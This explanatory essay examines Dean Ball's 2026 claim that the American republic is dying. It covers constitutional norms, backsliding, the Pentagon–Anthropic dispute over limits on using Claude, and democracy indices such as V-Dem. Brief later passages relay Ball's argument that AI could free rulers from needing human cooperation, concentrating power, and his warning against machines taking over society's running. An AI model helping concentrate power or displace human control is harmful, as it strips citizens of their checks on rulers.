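# Advanced AI and the "Deathbed of the Republic": Does Control of AI Threaten Democratic Institutions?

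## Republics, constitutional norms and control of AI

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, used the phrase "deathbed of the republic" in March 2026 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that it was becoming hard to discuss frontier AI honestly without admitting that the American republic was dying. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Ball's essay is part of a wider argument over whether a government or a company that controls such models could weaken the institutions that keep power accountable. Its vocabulary comes from constitutional law and political science, where several of the words have narrower meanings than in the news.

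### Republic and majority rule

A republic is a state in which office-holders exercise power under law, answer for how they use it, and share it among institutions that can check one another. The classic American definition requires less. In *Federalist, no. 39*, a January 1788 essay defending the draft US Constitution, James Madison wrote that all power in a republic must come, directly or indirectly, from "the great body of the people", and that officials must serve for a limited period, at the pleasure of whoever appoints them, or during good behaviour, as federal judges do. He did not consider Venice a republic, although most writers of his day did, because a few hereditary nobles held absolute power there.

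Neither condition requires that the majority get its way, and Madison did not want it always to do so. He had argued in *Federalist 10* that a "pure democracy," a small community whose citizens assemble and govern in person, cannot protect its weaker members once a majority shares a passion or an interest against them. His remedies were representation, which leaves decisions to elected delegates, and a large country, which contains so many interests that an oppressive majority seldom forms. He admitted that representation can backfire, because schemers may win the people's votes and then betray them.

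Modern democracies are all representative, so Madison's contrast no longer distinguishes between them. The remaining distinction is between majority rule and the limits on it. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026), the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, classifies a country as an electoral democracy if it has free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage and reasonably equal terms of competition. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects everyone's civil liberties equally. People who say the American republic is dying are mostly talking about these checks and legal protections.

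Ecuador shows how far majority rule can depart from republican government. Bermeo (2016) recounts in *On Democratic Backsliding* how President Rafael Correa proposed a constitutional assembly in 2007 and won 82 percent of the vote in a referendum on it. The elected assembly then forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over law-making. This is hard to fault as majority rule, but it weakened republican government by removing one of the bodies that could have stopped the president.

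### Law and norm

Unlike constitutional laws, which courts can enforce, constitutional norms are unwritten rules of restraint that office-holders follow although no court enforces them. *How Constitutional Norms Break Down* (Chafetz and Pozen, 2018) adds to the definition that most officials conform to the norm, and most expect others to approve of conformity and disapprove of breaches.

Axios' *Trump's DOJ purge backfires as courts toss Comey, James cases* (2025) describes how President Trump ousted a federal prosecutor in Virginia who had reportedly found too little evidence against James Comey, a former FBI director and critic of Trump, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. Trump then demanded on social media that the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, act against Comey and others. Bondi installed Lindsey Halligan, once Trump's personal lawyer, who obtained indictments of both Comey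 and James. In November 2025 Judge Cameron McGowan Currie threw out the indictments because Halligan's appointment was invalid. Federal law gives the attorney general 120 days to fill such a post temporarily. After that, the district's judges choose, and the 120 days had run out in May.

That order was legally binding, so Bondi could appeal it but could not proceed with the void indictments. The judge based it on the appointment, however, not on the president's demand. The demand broke the norm that the White House leaves prosecutors free of political direction. According to the advocacy group Protect Democracy's *Protecting DOJ from Political Interference* (2024), every administration since Nixon's has issued a "contacts policy" that channels communication between the White House and the Justice Department about particular cases. The president writes that policy and can rewrite it. Executive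 Functions' *The White House Counsel and the Adams Affair* says that the president may organize these matters almost as he likes, but that every administration from Ford's through Trump's first kept a buffer between the White House and the department.

The line between law and norm is not perfectly clear, since a defendant can ask a court to dismiss a vindictive prosecution. Comey did so when prosecutors charged him again, this time over a picture of seashells arranged to read "86 47". In its August 2026 reply, the department maintained that the local US attorney had decided on the charge independently, as the Washington Examiner's *No Trump influence behind ’86 47′ prosecution of James Comey* reports. It also argued that its independence from the president is, historically, "a myth", as quoted in The New Republic's *Justice Department Argues It’s OK if Trump Controls Them*. The two arguments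 are compatible, since the president could have had the power to direct the case without using it, but the second probably matters more. A norm is more likely to survive a breach that everyone recognizes as one than an official position that the rule never existed. For this reason, a note on the filing, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Justice Department Argues It’s OK if It’s Under Trump Control*, treats the theory as more significant than another violation in practice.

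Chafetz and Pozen would partly disagree. They argued that open defiance of a norm can be less worrying than quiet reinterpretation, in which officials claim to comply while the rule loses its force. People notice open defiance, and sometimes it leads to a law. Franklin Roosevelt broke the two-term tradition when he won a third and a fourth term, and the country soon wrote the limit into the Twenty-Second Amendment. But Chafetz and Pozen were writing during Trump's first term, when the Justice Department norm still stood. An amendment also needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and that much agreement about prosecutors seems unlikely today.

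### Coup, backsliding, aggrandizement and the end of a regime

Writers on democratic decline often run these four terms together. Two of them name methods, one names a process and one names an outcome.

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state elites to oust the sitting executive. In 1994 the army officer Yahya Jammeh led one in The Gambia, which until then had been one of Africa's few long-standing democracies. The country did not see a peaceful transfer of power until after the 2016 election. An elected leader can also stage a "self-coup" by suspending the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts five self-coups in democracies during the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

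Backsliding occurs when a state weakens the institutions that sustain its democracy. Bermeo's definition includes coups, but many later scholars use the word only for gradual weakening, which is now its ordinary meaning. Poland backslid after the Law and Justice party took office in 2015. Nord and colleagues record a turnaround after the 2023 election brought in a coalition under Donald Tusk. Democracy had not broken down by then, but Poland's score in 2025 was still below its 2015 level. Some of what the previous government left behind has been difficult to undo.

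Executive aggrandizement is the most studied form of backsliding. An elected head of government removes checks on executive power one at a time, through legal channels, and can present each step as the voters' wish. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a 2010 referendum on about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president appoint fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the council that governs the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Erdoğan had a strong popular mandate throughout, and Bermeo notes that some of his measures reduced the power of military and civilian elites whose democratic credentials were also poor.

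A regime ends when one system of rule has given way to another, by whatever route. Benin's democracy, for example, ended without a coup. Patrice Talon won a relatively free and fair presidential election in 2016, and by 2019, according to V-Dem's coding, democracy had broken down. The opposition returned to parliament in 2023 with 24 percent of the seats, but in 2025 Benin was still an autocracy that held elections.

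These differences affect what to look for. An AI-assisted coup would be sudden and plainly illegal, while AI-assisted aggrandizement might look like a series of purchasing decisions and lawful appointments, none of them alarming on its own.

### Real elections on a tilted field

Benin still holds elections but is no longer democratic. One term for this kind of regime is "competitive authoritarianism", which the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way proposed in 2002. In the definition quoted in the Journal of Democracy's *What Is Competitive Authoritarianism?*, formal democratic institutions remain the main route to power, but incumbents violate the rules so often that the regime falls short of minimum democratic standards. The opposition campaigns and the votes count, but the government uses the state to make opposing it difficult.

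Hungary under Viktor Orbán is the standard example. *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt, 2026) describes what happened to Origo, the country's most-read news site. The government used its control over licensing and public contracts to persuade Origo's parent company to fire the editor and later to put the site up for sale. A private company with ties to Orbán and ample money from government-allied banks outbid the competition, and the critical coverage stopped without censorship or ballot stuffing. Yet in April 2026, after sixteen years in power, Orbán's party lost an election by a landslide.

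Levitsky and colleagues hold that the United States crossed into competitive authoritarianism in 2025 and that it can still come back. Others think the label is wrong. NPR's *Is the U.S. slipping into 'Competitive Authoritarianism?'* reports that some scholars still see a democracy, in which people protest routinely and a late-night host whom the president wanted fired remains on the air. An article in American Affairs recalls the cases behind the concept, among them Serbia under Slobodan Milošević and Peru under Fujimori, where control of the media and harassment of opponents went far beyond hard-fought politics. V-Dem still counts the country as an electoral democracy, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) explains. Much of this is a dispute about how unfair political competition must be before the label applies. On either view, a democratic regime can end while the opposition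 keeps a real chance of voting the government out, so its end need not be permanent.

### Four kinds of control over a model

"Who controls frontier AI?" sounds like a question with one answer. At least four different powers hide in it:

- **Owning the model.** The owner holds the weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces, and decides whether to sell access and to whom.
- **Setting its training and refusals.** Developers train a model to carry out some requests and decline others. That behaviour goes with the model to every customer, and it takes effect without a judge or an inspector, though not with perfect reliability.
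- **Holding the contract to use it.** The customer chooses the tasks, within whatever terms the two sides have signed. A breach is a matter for lawyers, and it may come to light late or never.
- **Regulating it.** A legislature or an agency makes rules that bind owners and customers alike, including those who would never have agreed to them.

As of late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest publicly available models. For most customers, these companies hold both of the first two powers and write the standard terms for the third, but governments are less typical customers.

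In Anthropic's work for the US military, different parties held these powers. Under a deal that the Trump administration expanded in July 2025, the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) could use Anthropic's model Claude on classified work. Anthropic owned and trained Claude, and its largest investors included Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The department had the right to use the model and chose what to use it for. The contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that select and kill targets with no human involved. Congress could have settled both matters for every supplier, but it had passed no law on whether a company may write such policy limits into a defence contract. Ball points out that military suppliers routinely restrict how their products are used, for instance by naming countries where a communications system may not operate.

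Ball also warns against equating "democratic" control of AI with government control, and the definition of a republic gives a reason to take the warning seriously. A government consists of several institutions, and when one department signs a contract for a powerful model, the executive gains its use without a vote in Congress. A company that refuses a use on principle limits the executive, but nobody elected the company. In neither case do accountable office-holders check one another, as the definition requires.

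### Three separate questions

The first question is whether the American republic is declining. Most people who study this answer it without mentioning AI, by examining the conduct of Congress, the courts, prosecutors and elections.

To show that AI causes or speeds the decline, one has to explain how, because the two happening in the same years proves little. Ball says that the decline began at some point in his lifetime and had many causes, only one of which was technology. Someone could accept everything Levitsky and colleagues say about 2025 and still think AI had almost nothing to do with it. A healthy republic might also adopt AI tools that damage it later.

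AI might make democratic decline irreversible. Poland and Hungary turned back from decline by voting out their governments. India did the same in 1977, when Indira Gandhi called an election after nearly two years of emergency rule, with many opposition leaders still in prison, and lost. In each country, the government still faced an election it could lose and relied on many people to run the state, some of whom could refuse orders. If AI let a government do without those people, past recoveries would be a poor guide to whether a future decline could be reversed.

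## What Dean Ball's "deathbed of the republic" essay claims

Ball published the essay, *Clawed* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), on 2 March 2026, while he was working at the foundation, a think tank. He had advised the White House on AI until the previous summer and was the main staff author of its AI Action Plan, so he was criticizing an administration he had served.

Ball begins with his father's death, which took six months and ended in December 2014, and his son's birth eleven years later. He says neither happened at a single moment, and he thinks the American republic is also dying gradually. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been in conflict for months, and he describes their open break the week before the essay as the republic's "death rattle".

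The essay runs to about 4,000 words, and much of it is narrative or policy detail. As an argument, it has six premises:

1. The American republic began to die at some point in Ball's lifetime, from many causes at once.
2. Passing a law is no longer the normal way to settle national policy, so presidents and their appointees improvise with powers they already have.
3. A government that punishes a company for refusing its contract terms attacks private property and free speech.
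4. The treatment of Anthropic is a symptom of the republic's decline and did not cause it.
5. Advanced AI will help shape whatever political order comes next.
6. "Democratic" control of AI is a different thing from control by the government.

The essay's claims about decline, lawmaking and the next order are empirical. Whether the punishment was unlawful is a question for courts, but how much it should alarm anyone is a value judgement, as is most of the claim about democratic control. Calling the episode a symptom is an interpretation that facts can make more or less plausible.

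Ball says this dispute only made the republic's decline harder for him to deny. He does not claim that the dispute or AI killed the republic. In his telling, the republic has died and come back more than once, through several "foundings", and he hopes for another. He says he does not know whether Americans have the virtue and wisdom for one.

### Decline and lawmaking

The evidence for a long decline is mostly Ball's own testimony. He said on the economics podcast EconTalk (2026), recorded ten days after the essay appeared, that he had watched basic principles of the republic erode a little more each year for twenty years. He was 22 when his father died, so "my lifetime" starts around 1992. The host, Russ Roberts, agreed with the diagnosis but thought the trend could go back to Lyndon Johnson or even Franklin Roosevelt. If the decline began in the 1930s, it covers more than a third of the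 republic's history, which is too long for "dying" to mean much.

The premise would be weaker if constraints on presidents had held steady until very recently, or if they had fallen suddenly under one president, which would suggest sudden damage rather than a long decline. Ball rejects the idea that one president is responsible. He told Roberts that many readers on the left would assume a Democratic president could fix everything, but that he expects Democrats to do much the same things in a more "gentlemanly, technocratic fashion".

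Ball attributes the decline of lawmaking to incentives. Someone who wants a result soon, rather than in fifteen years, looks for a legal route other than passing a law. A president can count on only one term, so he uses his existing powers to pursue as many goals as he can. Ball had newer examples in June 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* covers his complaint that officials imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. He also objected to a voluntary testing programme for unreleased models, run mainly by intelligence agencies, because the government planned to classify its details.

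A political scientist might reply that this is how American government normally works. Glassman's *Most policy change isn't done by new law* argues that policy development is mainly an executive function: Congress sets broad goals and supplies authority, money and limits, and agencies work out the rest. His example is fuel-economy standards for cars. But this arrangement is fairly recent. According to a Hudson Institute essay on Congress, "informal rulemaking", in which an agency publishes a draft rule, collects comments and issues a final version, hardly existed before 1970.

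Glassman's point defeats the broad version of Ball's premise, because executive policymaking under a statute is not a sign of decay. But it does not address the 90 minutes' notice, or the use against a domestic supplier of a power meant for foreign adversaries. The premise would be easier to defend if it were limited to the claim that presidents increasingly act without the usual procedure, or with tools that Congress created for another purpose.

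The claim should also include the word "federal", because Ball himself praises the transparency rules in three state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Congress could still provide good evidence against him by passing a restriction on military AI that really bound the Pentagon. In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (The New York Times, 2026), a 6 March interview with Ezra Klein, Ball said he would love to see Congress write such restrictions into the annual defence bill. He warned that the text might prohibit less than it seemed to, because national security law defines words like "surveillance" so narrowly.

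### The punishment and what it violates

The Department of War wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic would not give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department moved to designate it a supply chain risk. Ball bases his argument about property on an analogy in which the military asks Google for everyone's individual search data and threatens the same designation if Google refuses. Google would still get paid, but it could not set terms or refuse the deal, and Ball thinks property without those rights is hardly property.

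The right to refuse is not absolute under American law, though. Ball accepts that the government could, in principle, use the Defense Production Act to commandeer a company's computing power. Since he does not reject compulsion itself, his objection must be that officials used a blacklist when Congress had written a different law for compelling suppliers, and that they aimed to ruin the company.

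Ball also makes an argument about speech. He told Klein that developers have to give a model something like a character, because no list of rules could cover every situation. He argued that choosing this character is a political act and a form of speech, so a government that destroys a company for choosing wrongly is punishing speech. He called that "fascism". Six days later he told Roberts that he was not trying to make a point about fascism. The two remarks are just about compatible, since the first was about one act, if the government carried it through, and the second was about his diagnosis of the country.

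The strength of the speech argument depends on the government's motive for the designation. Ball notes that senior officials who discussed it kept bringing up Anthropic's politics. But he also says the government may reasonably distrust a model's values, whatever they are, and remove the model from every military system, including those that contractors such as Palantir build on it. If that distrust was the real reason for the designation, the speech argument mostly fails.

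The harshest language in Ball's essay, "corporate murder", describes a penalty that the government threatened but did not impose. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had threatened to bar military contractors from any commercial relations with Anthropic, a power Ball doubted he had. The order that followed barred contractors only from using Claude in their work for the department. Ball still thought it grave, and reasonably asked on EconTalk whether Microsoft would have become what it is if the Pentagon had blacklisted Windows in the early 1990s. A final ruling that the designation was lawful and not retaliatory would count heavily against the legal part of the premise.

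The episode is poor evidence of institutional decay in the republic if it was a feud among a few powerful men. One reader who commented on the essay at Hyperdimensional preferred a simpler explanation based on the character of Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. Ball's own account gives this some support. He dates the conflict to Michael's arrival in the job and told Klein that grudges may explain why the department turned to OpenAI.

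One objection to Ball's argument is that institutions exist to keep feuds from becoming sanctions, so the test is whether anything stopped this one. If judges quickly stopped it and the government obeyed, the episode would be at least as much a sign of health as of decline. Ball half expected something like this, since he wrote that the matter might be partly resolved within a day.

### What Ball concedes

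Ball concedes much of the Pentagon's side of the original disagreement. He told Klein that political leaders, not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should decide when autonomous weapons are ready. A ban on such weapons, he said, "feels like a public policy more than it feels like a contract term". On EconTalk he saw "some truth" in the charge that Anthropic was using private power to set public policy. He finds the Pentagon's demand for all lawful use odd, since a contract for a missile contains no such phrase, but he granted for the sake of argument that it was reasonable. He would not have objected if the Pentagon had cancelled the contract because it disliked the terms.

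Ball also faults Anthropic. He thinks it rushed into classified work in 2024, when Claude could not yet do much of interest, and so invited the conflict earlier than necessary. In Amodei's place, he would have refused to sell until Congress had enacted protections. He admits this would have left the military with weaker tools.

These concessions make the argument stronger, because it no longer depends on Anthropic having been right. But the advice to wait for Congress is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. If passing a law is "increasingly a joke", a company that waits for one may wait a long time, and the military will probably buy from someone else in the meantime.

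### AI and the next political order

Ball ties the republic's future to AI because, he argues, institutions depend on the technology of their time. The modern state could not exist without printing or telecommunications. It also relies on governments lacking the staff to enforce every statute against everyone, a limit that nobody wrote into law. He recalls an intelligence agency's estimate that it would need eight million analysts to properly process what it collects in a year. AI could do much of that work, and citizens would then live under quite different conditions even if Congress had not changed the law.

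This forecast would be wrong if agencies absorbed AI as they absorbed the spreadsheet. Ball himself has since pointed to some evidence that AI's effects are arriving slowly. In an October lecture at Harvard, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people who expected machines to displace humans would have predicted far more joblessness by now if they had known what today's systems can do.

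Ball's view of democratic control follows from a suspicion of state power that he traces to his years in libertarian think tanks. Because the state, unlike companies, can lawfully use violence, he considers it close to the worst candidate for sole control of AI. He would rather have the public govern the technology through markets, the common law and a rule that a person is legally liable for whatever an AI agent does. He would still let the state use AI, and told Klein that he accepts a future in which police departments control autonomous lethal weapons, given proper controls, which he says do not exist yet.

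Most of this is a judgement about which abuse to fear more, but it also depends on the factual assumption that markets and courts can discipline a frontier AI company. If two or three firms end up supplying everyone, customers will have little power to punish any of them.

In *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI*, a Chronicles writer objected that the conversation with Klein contained no defence of letting private companies build these systems at all. The objection is partly right. Ball argues that private control is better than state control, which doesn't settle whether anyone should build such systems. The analyst Ben Thompson had written that the United States could not tolerate an independent power structure built on AI. Ball replied that this logic leads to nationalizing the companies, and that critics should say so. He accepts that his own view means private corporations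 will hold an extremely powerful technology for some time.

Other early responses changed Ball's claim. A week after the essay appeared, Derek Thompson released a podcast episode about the dispute titled *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (The Ringer, 2026). The title presents the technology as the threat to democracy, whereas Ball had written that the republic was already dying from many causes.

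### How the view changed after March

In June OpenAI hired Ball to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Ball regards frontier AI companies as new centres of political and economic power, and said he could not think clearly about them without working inside one. He also said he would have resigned over the Anthropic designation if he had still been in government, and that a government monopoly on frontier AI would frighten him under any president.

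Ball's view changed more in August, in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the first post on his team's blog. In March he had described AI as arriving when the republic was already in decline, but he now presented it as a possible cause of something worse. Ball argued that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and that machines may end that need. People could then lose power even if they still voted and remained formally free under their constitution. He ranked this concentration of power as the most serious long-run risk from AI. He proposed a Madisonian balance among competing powers and warned against both radical decentralization and control by "one company or oligopoly".

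By October he was attacking fatalism, telling a Harvard audience that he despised the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably take over the running of society. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He admitted that if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors, many basic tenets of liberalism might have to go. The lecture differs in tone from the deathbed essay, but it also has a different subject, human control in general rather than the American republic. In another Hyperdimensional post, "New Sages Unrivalled", he wrote that there is no plan for the coming era, and took heart from the thought that America has "always winged it".

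Since June, Ball has worked for a company with an obvious interest in keeping frontier AI in private hands. He told Klein that he preferred private control three months before he was hired, so the job did not create that preference, and he notes when he publishes that his views are his own. His later confidence that the state and the companies need each other too much for confiscation deserves more caution.

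### Can anything refute it?

Ball wrote that no machine will announce the republic's death, which leaves him open to the charge that nothing could prove him wrong. He doesn't say when the decline began or how to recognize the end, and he can call any improvement a rebirth.

His reply to one objection makes this look worse. Some people he respects said that American elections still work and their results still count. On EconTalk he called this "goalpost moving". He argued that elections are the easiest part of the system to verify, and so the part a president is least likely to tamper with, and that the founders would have been appalled to learn that mass voting was the one thing to survive. He is right about republics, since Madison wanted much more than majority rule, but if he accuses others of changing the standard, he ought to say what the standard is.

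It is possible to say. A blurry boundary does not make a claim untestable: doctors may not know the day on which an illness became terminal, but a patient who leaves hospice and lives another thirty years was not dying. Taken seriously, the metaphor predicts that existing institutions will not recover by ordinary means. Several things would count against that:

- Congress passes binding limits on the government's own use of AI.
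- A new president gives up powers that the last one used, which Ball expects neither party to do.
- Administrations keep obeying court orders they dislike. Ball calls the courts the one functioning branch, but says that both Biden and Trump have ignored parts of rulings.

"Rebirth" should count as a defense of the claim only if Americans had to build substantially new institutions to achieve it. The charge would fail if the essay included that condition, but it is mostly fair to the essay as Ball wrote it.

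### Three versions of the deathbed framing

People who repeat the phrase may mean quite different things by it.

- **Weak:** Checks on the presidency, above all Congress, have weakened over decades, and nobody should make AI policy on the assumption that they work well. A full recovery remains possible.
- **Moderate:** The decline has gone so far that a change of president will not reverse it. Recovery would take deliberate rebuilding, and AI will affect how that goes.
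- **Strong:** The republic is in its last stage, and what follows will probably not be a republic.

Ball's hospice imagery suggests that the republic is unlikely to recover, but his stated beliefs are more moderate. In the essay he hopes for another founding, and he told Roberts he suspected that one was already under way. His advice on AI assumes only that the republic is in poor health, not that it is dying. He said he might trust the executive with AI if this were 1923 and Calvin Coolidge were president, but that he does not trust it today because the republic is "in not very good health".

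The weak version depends on the long-run record of Congress and the courts. The best evidence on the moderate version will be what the next president does with the powers this one has used. The strong version requires a reason why the United States would fail where other countries have recovered, and "Clawed" does not give one. The best candidate is Ball's August argument that AI could free rulers from needing the people they rule.

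## Is American democracy failing? The measurements and the 2026 elections

The claim that the American republic is in deep decline can be tested without considering AI. Several organizations score democracy in most countries each year, and in November 2026 the United States held the first nationwide elections of Trump's second term. The American scores fell in 2025, though by very different amounts. The elections went better than many observers had feared.

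### How V-Dem scores a country

The most quoted figure is the Liberal Democracy Index from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with limits on executive power. According to the statement accompanying V-Dem's latest data, country experts, many of them academics, answer questions about topics such as media censorship and whether officials follow the rules. Typically five or more experts rate each item separately.

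Experts can agree on the facts and still give different ratings, because some are stricter than others. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model that estimates how strict and how consistent each expert is while it estimates the country's score. V-Dem also asks experts to rate invented cases, to help compare their standards. The model produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

V-Dem then groups the ratings. Its Electoral Democracy Index (E) covers clean elections, suffrage, elected officials, and freedom of association and expression. A liberal component (L) covers constraints by the legislature, constraints by the courts, and individual liberties together with equality before the law. The headline index combines them:

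Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The last term multiplies the two parts, so a country gets full credit for strong courts only if it also scores well on electoral democracy.

V-Dem's headline score for the United States fell 24 percent, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. Its electoral index fell 12 percent, from 0.84 to 0.74. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true 2025 headline score is between 0.51 and 0.62, and even the top of that range is well below the 2024 estimate. Only 36 of V-Dem's more than 25,000 yearly country scores, which go back to 1789, show a larger one-year drop. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

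Almost none of the fall in the American scores concerns voting. V-Dem rescores the conduct of elections only in election years, so its 2025 figures carry over the ratings for 2024, when the vote was free and fair. The electoral democracy index still fell by 12 percent, which is easy to misread as a finding about elections. It fell because the index includes freedom of expression, where experts saw more censorship and less academic freedom. Based on the published scores and the formula, roughly half of the headline drop comes through the electoral index.

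Congress's ability to constrain the president fell most steeply. Nord and colleagues report that its score dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest level in over a century. The equivalent score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

### A fall of 24 percent or of 3

Other organizations recorded much smaller declines than V-Dem did. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares V-Dem's scores with those of Freedom House, an American advocacy and research group, and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a forecasting business.

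| Year | V-Dem (0 to 1) | Freedom House (0 to 100) | EIU (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.80 | 93 | 8.22 |
| 2010 | 0.85 | 94 | 8.18 |
| 2015 | 0.85 | 90 | 8.05 |
| 2016 | 0.83 | 89 | 7.98 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | 83 | 7.92 |
| 2023 | 0.79 | 83 | 7.85 |
| 2024 | 0.75 | 84 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 0.57 | 81 | 7.65 |
| Change, 2024 to 2025 | −24% | −3.6% | −2.5% |

All three indices put the United States at its lowest point in these two decades. But V-Dem lowered the US score by 18 percent of the full scale in one year, while Freedom House lowered it by 3 percent and the EIU by 2 percent.

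Part of the gap comes from what each organization counts. Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties with 25 questions, each worth up to four points. Many concern things a domineering president may leave alone, such as freedom of movement, and because scores move in whole points, an institution can weaken considerably before its score drops. The EIU includes political participation and political culture. An angry electorate that votes and protests more can raise the participation score while checks on the president weaken. V-Dem's index gives much more weight to those checks, which changed the most in 2025.

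Another part of the gap probably comes from who does the rating. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, asks hundreds of colleagues to rate American democracy as a whole from 0 to 100. The average rating fell 18 percent, from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025. That is much closer to V-Dem's result, and both projects rely heavily on academics.

### Can expert ratings be trusted?

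The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that ratings like these may exaggerate decline. They looked at indicators that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and attacks on journalists, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have grown more pessimistic as talk of backsliding spread. They did not claim to have ruled out the possibility that leaders had moved to subtler methods that these indicators would miss.

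A group of V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied that the supposedly objective indicators also involve judgement and leave out much of what democracy means. For example, an incumbent can lose because of a recession, so a defeat is weak evidence about the state of the courts. The group found little support in V-Dem's own data for the idea that experts had become harsher over time.

Neither side was writing about the United States in 2025, so their exchange doesn't settle the American case. Some simple counts are consistent with the judgment of V-Dem's experts. Trump signed 225 executive orders that year, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. But the president's party then lost heavily in an election, which is the kind of evidence Little and Meng prefer.

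Partisan feeling is another reason for caution. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who called American democracy a good example for other countries rose from 17 percent in 2024 to 38 percent in March 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 22 to 12 percent. Academics lean left, and partisan feeling may affect their ratings too. But V-Dem's score also fell during Joe Biden's last year in office, from 0.79 to 0.75, which is hard to explain if its experts were simply favoring the president they liked.

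Public opinion has not moved along party lines in every survey. *Assessing Democracy in America before the Midterms* (Fisher, 2026) describes a Kettering Foundation and Gallup survey of more than 23,000 adults, taken between April and June. Fifty-six percent said democracy was doing poorly, and most of the past year's loss of confidence came from Republicans and independents who lean Republican.

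Nord and colleagues report that the rating for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3 out of 4 between 2023 and 2025. Some of that drop must be the ordinary effect of one-party control, which a different Congress could reverse within months. In 2023 and 2024 Republicans controlled the House under a Democratic president and had every reason to investigate him, but in 2025 one party held the presidency and both chambers. One-party control can't explain all of the drop, since the United States has often had one-party government and V-Dem has never recorded such a large yearly drop in legislative constraints.

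It is therefore fairly certain that American democracy has declined, but uncertain by how much. It would be unwise to base an argument on the 24 percent figure alone, or on the accompanying comparison with occupied countries.

### Twenty years or two presidencies?

The indices differ on whether American democracy has eroded steadily for twenty years, as Ball claims. V-Dem's index has the most alarming figure for 2025 but supports his claim least. Its score for the United States rose from 0.79 in 2005 to 0.85 in 2008 and stayed at about that level until 2015. It fell sharply when Trump first took office, regained about half of that loss under Biden, and then fell much further. This looks like two periods of damage rather than steady erosion.

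The Freedom House and EIU scores fit Ball's account better. Both show a slow decline that began before Trump entered politics. On each scale, about two-fifths of the US decline from its peak to 2025 had happened by the end of 2016. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) describes the fall since 2005 as a "sustained deterioration". The EIU downgraded the country from "full" to "flawed" democracy in 2016, when its score fell below 8.

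None of these indices directly measures the decline of lawmaking, which is Ball's particular complaint. V-Dem's experts still gave Congress 0.86 for constraining the president in 2024, which suggests that Congress could check a president long after it had stopped legislating much. The evidence for a long decline is better for lawmaking than for oversight, and the sudden loss of oversight in 2025 is separate from that decline.

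Speed also affects whether "decline" is the right word. Nord and colleagues calculate that Viktor Orbán took more than four years to lower Hungary's score as much as the American score has fallen since 2023, and that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Narendra Modi in India each took about a decade. A fast fall leaves less time to organize against it, but it may also be shallower, because a president who acts by executive order has not necessarily captured the courts or rewritten the constitution.

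### What the Supreme Court allowed and refused

The Supreme Court's record in these two years is mixed. Several rulings strengthened the president:

- In May 2025 the Court let Trump remove members of two labour agencies while their lawsuits continued, although Congress had protected them from dismissal without cause.
- In *Trump v. CASA*, decided that June, it held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for the whole country when only some people have sued. Opponents now depend more on class actions.
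- In September 2025 it let the administration hold back about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved.

The Court ruled against Trump in other cases. In May 2025 it stopped the government from deporting a group of Venezuelans under the 1798 Alien Enemies Act because they had not had a fair chance to object. In December it refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a lawsuit over the deployment continued. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not give him the power to impose tariffs.

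Broadly, the Court has given the president more control over the executive branch and has resisted some new presidential powers over people outside it. The foreign-aid order does not fit this pattern well. Control of spending is one of Congress's main checks on a president, and a president who can decline to spend money Congress has approved weakens that check without winning a vote in Congress.

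After the tariff ruling, Trump called the justices "fools" and "lapdogs" and imposed a 10 percent global tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues describe this as circumventing the Court in effect. But he did stop relying on the power that the Court had denied him, and he turned to a law that Congress wrote for tariffs, with limits on their size and duration. The episode is mildly reassuring by Ball's test, which is whether administrations obey rulings they dislike.

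### The midterms as a test

In March 2026, the V-Dem Institute quoted Staffan Lindberg, who led its Democracy Report, as calling the upcoming midterms "a critical test for the quality of elections". He said the American score would fall further if the election indicators also declined.

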